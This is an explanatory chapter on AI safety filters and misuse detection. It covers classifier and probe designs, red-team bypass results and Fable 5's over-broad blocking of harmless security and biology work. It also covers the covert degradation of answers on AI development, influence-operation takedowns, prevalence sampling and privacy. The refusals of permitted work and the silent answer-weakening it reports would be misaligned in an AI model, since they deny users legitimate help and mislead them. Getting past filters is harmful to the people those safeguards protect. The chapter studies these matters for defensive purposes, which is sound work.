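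| Filter | Violations caught | Harmless messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 1% false positives | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| One stage, 0.1% false positives | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| Two stages, independent errors | 9,025 | 999 | 90% |
| Two stages, 30% of false alarms confirmed | 9,025 | 29,970 | 23% |

Shared errors also fall unevenly on users. If errors were random, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would give someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block that week. In reality, most users might never have a message wrongly blocked, while a toxicologist would have several blocked a day.

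### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for replies. It increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of live traffic, which would be 38,000 of our ten million messages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's successor system, which needs much less computation. Both systems guard against a narrow set of harms, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

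The researchers first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the reply in the context of the request. This made the filter harder to defeat but raised its running cost by half. They then put a classifier about a third the size in front of it, which passed about 10 per cent of traffic to the main one. The small classifier could raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its flags only triggered a second check.

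In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

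The probe has to score a reply while the model is still generating it, but each exchange in its training data has only one label. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the probe.

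If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This combination worked better than pairing two separate classifiers. On a set of past jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so the probe was more likely than a second classifier to flag an attempt that the first had missed. The errors of the probe and the classifier were still not fully independent, and the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, so a deployer that uses a hosted model has to rely on the developer to run one.

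Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
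| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a newer implementation of the 2025 design, which is why it refused less traffic than the original. The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter classified live traffic without blocking it. Out of ten million exchanges, it would have sent about 550,000 to the second stage and refused 5,000. An outsider can't tell how many of those refusals would have been mistakes, but even if all of them were, the false positive rate would be about 0.05 per cent.

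The cost saving is large and well supported, but the security improvement is less certain because it depends on a single vulnerability. Even if the final system were no better than the one in the first row, testers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one vulnerability about 12 per cent of the time. The successful attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody in about 1,700 hours of testing got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, which is more reassuring. However, experts outside the paid programme did find attacks that worked on all the questions against the version with a small classifier in front, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

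Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers tried two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4 as it answered difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and to 32.3 per cent with the other. This loss of accuracy provides some protection, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

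### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked many requests that it believed were harmless. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the same request can come from an attacker or from someone defending a network. Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
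|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of a power supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, though some get blocked by mistake |

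The "safety margin" is the group of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. It covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the company made this margin much larger than for any earlier model.

The margin is meant to reduce the number of dangerous requests that the classifier misses and to limit what a jailbreak can achieve. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour, and someone who gets slightly past the boundary is more likely to reach a harmless task inside the margin than help with an attack. A bypass reported by Amazon researchers led to a temporary suspension of the model in June. Anthropic put it in this minor category, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new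 classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Security professionals were already complaining about such mistakes. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, wrote that the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking for secure code triggered the filter, although Anthropic lists secure coding as benign. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

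When a request to Fable 5 set off a filter, the user usually got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead and a notice of the switch, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. This is better than a refusal, but it lowers the quality of the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark for agents, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 per cent for those diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0 per cent, so the filters apparently diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks.

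When users asked about developing advanced AI models, Anthropic at first made the answers worse without telling them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that did this without telling him "categorically misaligned". Within days the company apologised and switched to a visible fallback. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to build. This argument has some merit, since a notice tells an attacker that an attempt has failed. But hidden filtering also misleads the people it catches by mistake, who can't appeal and may rely on a deliberately weakened answer, and a health insurer could not defend doing that.

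Anthropic said it had expected the wider complaints. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks to a weaker model, Opus 5, on biology questions fell by about 85 per cent. People could now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

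The 85 per cent figure is good for users, but it doesn't by itself show that the classifier improved, because a company can always reduce false alarms by blocking less. Anthropic checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with dangerous uses, but it didn't report recall for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from more accurate classification and how much from blocking less.

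By September, the filters were costing Anthropic some business. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Some users of Fable 5.1, released that month, could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin for the model because its hacking abilities had increased, and its filters remained more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5.

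A wide margin makes most sense when one missed request could lead to a catastrophe and most users rarely ask about the subject. It makes less sense for the insurer, because blocking every question that might conceivably involve a drug overdose would turn away many of the patients the chatbot is supposed to help. The insurer could instead use a wide margin only to decide which conversations get a second check.

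Filters that check one exchange at a time also miss abuse spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, partly to catch such abuse and partly to reduce false positives. Customers with confidential data therefore have to consider the loss of privacy as well as the harm from wrongful blocks.

### Moderation of generated images

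Filters for images can be much weaker than the best filters for text. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three moderation tools on 1,500 images from five open image generators. A language model rewrote ordinary news captions into prompts for five kinds of harm. The test also included images made from the original captions, for comparison. Eight people rated the images, and each image received at least four ratings. The table gives each tool's recall and then its precision.

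| Harm | OpenAI Moderation | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Violence | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

Some of these failures come from the threshold rather than the tool. Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted an image as flagged if its score was above 0.5. At that threshold, OpenAI's tool caught only 14.9 per cent of self-harm images, but it scored a random self-harm image higher than a random image without self-harm about 95 per cent of the time. A deployer could catch many more by blocking at a lower score. For stereotypes, all three tools ranked images no better than chance, so changing the threshold wouldn't help.

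The results for hate and stereotypes are a harsh test, because OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no specific categories for them. The researchers checked whether these tools flagged such images for any reason. They also counted mildly harmful images as violations, and their eight raters, all of Greek cultural background, agreed less about hate and stereotypes than about the other harms. Because the researchers switched off the generators' external safety filters, the study doesn't measure how often a commercial image service would show such images.

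Precision would also be much lower in live use. If 0.1 per cent of a service's images were sexual, rather than about 12 per cent as in the test, Rekognition's precision would fall from 65 per cent to just over 1 per cent at the same error rates.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the tools learned mostly from real photographs and do worse on synthetic ones. If so, training on generated images should help. The problem with stereotypes would be harder to fix, because people may disagree about whether a picture demeans anyone.

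### What the mathematics rules out

Better training can improve all these filters, but some researchers have tried to prove that it can never make them perfect. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Vassilev's proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

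Vassilev imagines a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. Vassilev then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this forbidden prompt is longer than *n* bits". Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words, so there are infinitely many such prompts. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

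Suppose a program searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for one of the prompts, and then prints that prompt. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to store, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. If it ever printed a prompt, a short program would have produced something that the checker had confirmed no short program could produce. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

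Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy goes further than the proof supports. The statements that the checker can't verify are about program length, and a filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints the request. A filter that blocks every message is also a finite rule, and no prompt can evade it. Such a filter is useless, so a convincing impossibility result has to require that the filter also let acceptable messages through.

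Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) include this requirement in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They consider a model that could produce any finite text and a filter that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They prove that such a filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets this condition, but an idealised ban on programs that would do damage when run does not, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do. For a policy like that, any filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that never passes a forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones.

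Real models have a limit on the length of their input and output. Vassilev offers another theorem for this case, but Amer and colleagues count outputs of limited length among those that a filter can judge perfectly. In principle, someone could list every possible text with the correct verdict. But Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to go through every string that fits into a modern model's context window. The obstacle for a real chatbot is therefore mainly practical, and the fact that testers keep finding jailbreaks is better evidence of it than either proof.

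Neither result gives an error rate. A filter could in theory make infinitely many mistakes and still get fewer than one in a million real messages wrong. Vassilev's proof also gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. NIST passes on Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails as new attacks appear, and limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make an attack take more time and resources than an attacker has, so the 30 hours a tester needed to get past Anthropic's filter may be a more useful figure than any claim of complete protection.

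Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and kind of attacker, instead of a rule that a system must "never" produce output defined by its meaning or effect. Where a company needs exact enforcement, they favour controlling actions instead of text, as the insurer does when it limits each session to one member's records.

They also warn that blocking more text isn't automatically safer. If the insurer blocked every reply that mentions both ibuprofen and warfarin, its chatbot could never approve ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, but it also couldn't warn the patient about bleeding.

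## Finding abusive users and measuring what gets through

Even a filter that judged every message correctly would miss some abuse, because people can build a harmful project out of requests that are each harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. A press officer might have asked for much the same text, but this user told the model to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, and a network of fake accounts spread them.

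Sometimes most of the evidence lies outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who had ChatGPT write posts recommending articles by the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. A filter applied to the conversation would detect only a polite recommendation. OpenAI's investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers whom the institute claimed as its own told Fortune the affiliation was false.

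Reviewing an account's whole history helps identify abusive users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. A user who sends 500 harmless messages would get about five flags, and only about one such user in 5,000 would get 15 or more by chance. An account with 15 flags therefore deserves a closer look, but not an automatic ban. Among a million such users, about 200 would reach 15 flags by chance, and a toxicologist whose questions the filter repeatedly misclassifies would be far more likely to reach that number.

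An abuser can keep each account's flag count low by using several accounts. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce roughly 100 batches of fake news. If each batch had drawn one flag, a typical account would have collected only three or four.

### From a signal to a sanction

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company deals with such users. Staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they have learned. Banning accounts is a practice from trust and safety, while following one adversary through many incidents comes from security. Anthropic gives each group a number, such as GTG-54006 for the Bangladeshi operation, and publishes "indicators", such as web domains, that other companies can search for in their own records.

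The first signal may come from a classifier, a tip or the open web. Anthropic found the Kenyan account after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on ChatGPT, and a lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate a Russian-run account that wrote about African politics. The timing of posts exposed a network of about 70 fake local news sites, which published almost identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

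Investigators can look for abusive users' other accounts by comparing payment cards, devices, network addresses, working hours and the wording of prompts. Each of these is weak evidence by itself. Hundreds of people in an office can share a network address, so a team that links accounts by address alone may close the whole office's accounts because of one employee. Many people also have innocent reasons to use a VPN, which hides their location. It is safer to require several signals that are unlikely to coincide, such as a shared payment card and the same unusual output format.

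Someone also has to check who was using the account. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole companies' keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests would have appeared to come from the paying customer whose key was stolen. Banning the account would have punished that customer, who needed a warning and a new key.

First suspicions about a user are often wrong, and a mistaken severe sanction can do serious harm, so sanctions should become stricter only as the evidence grows. A company might use a scale like this one.

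| Evidence | Sanction | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged request | Block the reply and name the rule | A moment's annoyance |
| Repeated flags with no clear purpose | Warn the user; give later messages a second check | Slower replies |
| A violation that a reviewer has confirmed | Suspend the account for a fixed period | Loss of the service until an appeal succeeds |
| Confirmed fraud across linked accounts | Close them all and share indicators | Innocent users lose accounts, and other companies may copy the error |

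An appeal does little good if the user doesn't know which rule the company applied or if the person who made the decision also reviews it. Investigators can fairly withhold some details, since explaining how they linked 29 accounts would help other propagandists avoid detection, but they can still name the rule and the approximate dates. A member whom the health insurer suspends from its chatbot still needs to know what the plan covers, so the insurer's suspension notice should also include the helpline number. The insurer's bans should be harder to evade than most, because a member can't easily get a second policy under another name.

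When companies share information about users they have banned, bans become more effective, but a wrong ban can do more harm. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme lets companies warn each other about people who exploit children. Potapov puts its total at more than two million signals, which have supported over 350,000 enforcement actions. Such a scheme makes it much harder for abusers to move between services. But if one company reverses a ban on appeal and doesn't withdraw its warning, the person it wrongly accused may lose accounts at companies that never saw the original conversation.

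Finally, providers use investigators' findings to adjust their filters. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover behaviour patterns that distinguished the most dangerous users.

### Three operations from the 2026 reports

In the Bangladeshi operation, one person automated the production of fake news with a program called "fake_news_3.py", which asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts in each batch. According to Anthropic, it produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in Bengali favouring the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. The operator aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Another script could schedule YouTube videos a month ahead. Anthropic found the accounts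 through its own investigations, banned them, built detectors for this pattern of behaviour and passed indicators to the video platforms. Videos that matched the output appeared on several Bangladeshi channels, but the investigators found no evidence of a wider audience.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that used both a chatbot and human workers. Scammers very probably based in Cambodia advertised a dating service called "Klub Romantis" to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram. There, a human "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks, ending with a demand the scammers called "the kill".

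OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and a business customer that had connected the chatbot to its models. It doesn't say what first drew its attention, but the scammers had hidden very little. They used ChatGPT for their bookkeeping and staff reports, and one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. Their messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify this, and staff have a motive to exaggerate when reporting to a boss. Another Cambodian operation posed as lawyers recovering money for fraud victims. The evidence for that one was better because the FBI and a law firm that the scammers impersonated had issued public warnings.

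The most elaborate case is a Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through an invented director, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. Its local employees wrote most of the material and apparently did not know they worked for Russians.

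The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports covered wages, hiring and dismissals, and OpenAI's investigators concluded from them that the Russians probably controlled the centre. OpenAI banned the accounts and informed the authorities. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government issued a denial.

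### How far the propaganda travelled

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far the material spread beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | Evidence of reach | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform and no sign of a real audience | The Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several platforms, but no sign of reaching real communities | A Malaysian election campaign with about 1,000 fake accounts |
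| 3 | Several platforms and some sign of a real audience | The Burke Institute |
| 4 | Publication by established news outlets | Almost 100 Iranian articles under invented bylines |
| 5 | In this case, fact-checks and official denials | The Social Research Center |

Companies seem to apply the scale slightly differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3, although its lack of a wider audience fits Category 2 better. A high category also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The Iranian articles appeared in about a dozen real outlets but often drew few comments or reactions. A government may deny a rumour about water because many people believe it, or because an official wants to stop it before it spreads during a tense week. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

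A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. One tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI. The sample is small, but it suggests that propagandists still find it hard to reach an audience even though they can now produce text easily.

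Bans don't always end an operation. OpenAI first reported on a network called "Newstop Africa" in October 2024, and in 2025 the network was still posting videos, now with an AI newsreader, though its core X account had only 172 followers. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead despite the refusal. None of the campaign's videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views, and the user complained that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The social platforms probably did more to limit the campaign than the model's refusal did.

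Banning such a user also stops investigators from seeing what the group is doing. OpenAI learned about the Takaichi campaign, and much else about Chinese operations against dissidents, because this person kept using ChatGPT to edit reports. A team that delays a ban can learn more and warn more targets, but it also lets a known abuser continue. That is easier to justify when the user is editing reports than when the user is stealing from someone's bank account.

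### What practitioners expect

Threat reports are a poor guide to the overall balance between attackers and defenders, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Kelley and colleagues asked people who do the work about this balance in five workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The 43 participants came from 15 countries and included people from companies, universities and civil society.

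Each workshop lasted six hours. Participants wrote about memorable experiences with generative AI and changes they expected within two years, then discussed how attackers might use it. They also wrote optimistic stories about AI preventing harm. Four researchers analysed the transcripts, videos and cards for common themes.

All five groups expected generative AI to help both attackers and defenders, but attackers first. They thought it would let one person do the work of many, bring in people without technical skill and produce convincing messages in languages the attacker doesn't speak. Several also worried about chatbots that encourage a lonely or angry user's worst plans. For defenders, they hoped for better detection, faster investigations and less exposure of moderators to traumatic material.

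The groups disagreed about how much would change. The child safety experts expected a flood of new images to overwhelm defences built to recognise old ones. The anti-scam experts expected a continuing arms race in which each side gains. The election experts thought the effect might be modest, since there was already more falsehood online than anyone could moderate. Kelley and colleagues conclude that a company shouldn't expect one set of procedures to work for every kind of harm.

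The participants also disagreed about automating the easy decisions. Automation would free moderators for hard cases, but one expert on hate and harassment feared that managers would see cheap software removing the worst material while expensive moderators puzzled over what looked like a poem, and would fire the moderators. Another participant pointed out that easy cases also help train new moderators and remind a team where its boundaries are.

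These are the participants' expectations, not measurements. The workshops took place in Google's offices, four of the five authors work for Google, and some of the optimism came from asking participants for optimistic stories. The Bangladeshi operator's output supports the participants' fear about scale. The 2026 reports give less support to the idea that more output brings more influence.

### Estimating what gets through

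The number of accounts a company bans doesn't show how much abuse it misses. If Anthropic had banned 1,600 accounts for cyber misuse instead of 832, the cause could have been more abuse, better detection or a stricter rule. Trust-and-safety teams therefore estimate prevalence, the share of all live traffic that violates the policy, by having people read random samples.

The service described earlier handles ten million messages a day, and its filter flags 109,400 of them. The team draws separate samples from the flagged and unflagged messages, because a single random sample of a few thousand would contain only a handful of violations.

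| | All messages | Messages read | Violations found | Estimated violations | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 109,400 | 1,000 | 87 | 9,500 | 7,700 to 11,600 |
| Unflagged | 9,890,600 | 5,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 50 to 11,000 |

Reviewers find violations in 8.7 per cent of the flagged sample, which implies about 9,500 violations among all 109,400 flagged messages. They find one violation in a sample of 5,000 unflagged messages, which implies about 2,000 among all unflagged messages. The estimated total is about 11,500, a prevalence of 0.115 per cent.

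The first estimate is more reliable than the second. It is based on 87 violations, so one more or fewer would hardly change it. The second is based on a single message. Without that message in the sample, the reviewers would have reported no missed violations, and a second violation would have doubled the estimate to 4,000. The upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, shown in the last column, is more than 200 times the lower end.

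The filter's recall is just as uncertain. The best estimate is 83 per cent, or 9,500 out of 11,500 violations. The same sample is also consistent with a recall of over 99 per cent, if the filter missed only 50 violations, and with one of about 46 per cent, if it missed 11,000.

Suppose the filter missed 500 violations a day. A sample of 5,000 unflagged messages would contain none about 78 per cent of the time, and the team would report that nothing got through. It would contain exactly one about 20 per cent of the time, and the team would report 2,000 missed violations. A sample this size could never produce an estimate of 500. A manager who saw the figure go from zero to 2,000 in a week might order an investigation when nothing had changed.

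Reading more messages improves the estimate slowly. To know the missed total to within about 20 per cent, the team needs to find around 100 missed violations. At a rate of one in 5,000, that means reading 500,000 messages, which would take one person more than 1,000 working days at a message a minute. Oversampling messages that scored just below the filter's threshold requires less reading, because violations are more common there. The team then gets a good count of the abuse that the filter nearly caught, but learns little about a sextortion script so politely worded that it scored very low.

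The team also has to decide whether to sample messages, conversations or accounts. A reviewer who sees one Kenyan tweet about electricity prices will mark it harmless, so a sample of messages could miss a whole campaign. Sampling conversations or accounts would catch more of it, but each one takes much longer to read.

### Who reads the conversations

All of these methods require someone to read messages that users thought were private. In the sample of 5,000 unflagged messages, 4,999 come from people who broke no rule. At the health insurer, a stranger could read about a member's miscarriage or drinking.

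Software usually checks first, and people then review what it flags, along with random samples and material that investigators pull from suspicious accounts. The threat reports show how much investigators can learn. OpenAI's staff saw the romance scammers' lists of victims, who may never have used ChatGPT or accepted its terms. Anthropic connected three Iranian propaganda operations to state institutions partly through what users wrote about their jobs and locations, and partly through footers on their documents.

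The case for reading users' conversations is that much of what investigators find is worse than the intrusion. Anthropic's report includes a consultant for Mali's security authorities who used Claude to design a system for intercepting calls on all the country's mobile networks, and a Chinese operation that looked for Uyghurs in Syria whom it could pressure through relatives at home. A company that never looked would have kept helping both. The objection is that an Iranian dissident who uses a VPN to reach Claude leaves the same traces as an Iranian propagandist, and has far more to lose if the records leak or a government demands them. Some people will also stop asking about symptoms, debts or violent partners if they think staff may read the question. Workshop participants raised similar privacy and human rights concerns about monitoring.

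A company can review conversations for abuse while intruding less on users' privacy if it removes names before a reviewer sees a sample, records who opened each conversation, and lets only a few trained people read everything in an account. Some users may still be identifiable, since a conversation that mentions a rare disease and a small town may reveal who wrote it even without a name.

Deciding how long to keep users' text involves a similar conflict. With the 30 days of text that Anthropic keeps for Fable 5, an investigator can reconstruct a campaign that produces batches every day, but not one whose operator returns every two months. Keeping text for a year would help investigators reconstruct the second kind, but it would also give a hacker about twelve times as much to steal. A company could delete the text after a month and keep only the classifier's scores for longer, but a user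 suspended over an old score would then have no record to show that the message was harmless.

Deciding whether to call the police is harder still. The law settles it for some material, but the company usually has to judge vague threats itself. Suppose that in a month reviewers pass a specialist 200 conversations that might describe plans to hurt someone, ten of which describe real plans. If the specialist recognises nine of the ten and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the other 190, the police receive about 19 names, and roughly half belong to people who pose no danger, such as novelists or people venting anger. A stricter standard would spare many of them but might miss a killer. It seems reasonable to require an identifiable target and signs that the danger is near, and to have a second person confirm the judgement. If a member talks of suicide, the insurer should first bring in its trained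 staff, because armed officers can make a crisis worse. It should call emergency services when a life is in immediate danger.

Some business customers avoid most of this by buying a service with no data retention, where the developer deletes each request once the model has answered it. A hospital or law firm may have no other lawful way to use a hosted model. Filters can still block a request as it arrives, but afterwards the developer can't reread it, group it with others, include it in a prevalence estimate or reconsider it on appeal. Deletion also makes it harder to investigate misuse of the customer's own account. If a thief used the customer's key for three weeks, the developer might notice an unusual volume of traffic but couldn't see what the thief had asked for.

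Abusers would like the same privacy, so a developer has good reason to offer it only to customers whose identity and business it has checked. An insurer that chooses it should keep its own logs, set its own rules for access and deletion, and have its own staff read the samples. Members' medical questions then stay with a company that already holds their records, but no one will read the samples unless the insurer's staff do.

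## False information and unsafe advice when nobody is attacking

Some of the worst replies that the insurer's staff find in those samples will be to people who meant no harm. For example, a patient on warfarin might ask whether ibuprofen is safe and believe the chatbot's wrong answer. There is no attacker, so security staff can't begin as they usually do, by asking who attacked and how they got in. A filter on requests would normally let the question through because it is innocent, and suspending the patient's account would make no sense.

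The damage also depends on who reads the answer. A pharmacist would ignore wrong advice to take a pill, while a patient might follow it, so a severity rating based on the text alone would miss most of the difference. More people now rely on AI answers. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries in which 38 per cent of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent in 2025. Fewer use it for news. *Trust in news hits record low* (Advanced Television, 2026) puts the figure at 10 per cent worldwide and 16 per cent among people under 35.

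### How often chatbots get the news wrong

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims in January repeated them more than 28 per cent of the time. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard normally tests each claim with three prompts, including a neutral one, one that assumes the claim is true, and one meant to get round the model's safeguards. The 28 per cent figure therefore covers both misuse and ordinary use, and someone asking an innocent question would probably get fewer false answers.

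The trend is also hard to interpret. NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots gave false replies to 35 per cent of prompts in August 2025, almost double the 18 per cent of a year earlier. But the chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false replies rose from 26 to 35 per cent. About half of the overall increase therefore came from answering questions that the chatbots used to decline.

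Results can also swing from month to month. NewsGuard (2025) reported a combined rate of false answers and non-answers of 40 per cent in June 2025, and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 25 per cent for July. The chatbots can't have improved that much in a month, and NewsGuard had switched to new claims. Each audit's 330 answers cover only ten claims, so a fall from 35 to 28 per cent is weak evidence of progress.

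A newer experiment, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), left out the hostile prompts. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The rest included muddled answers, such as one from Meta AI that presented a false story as a magazine's reporting and mentioned doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

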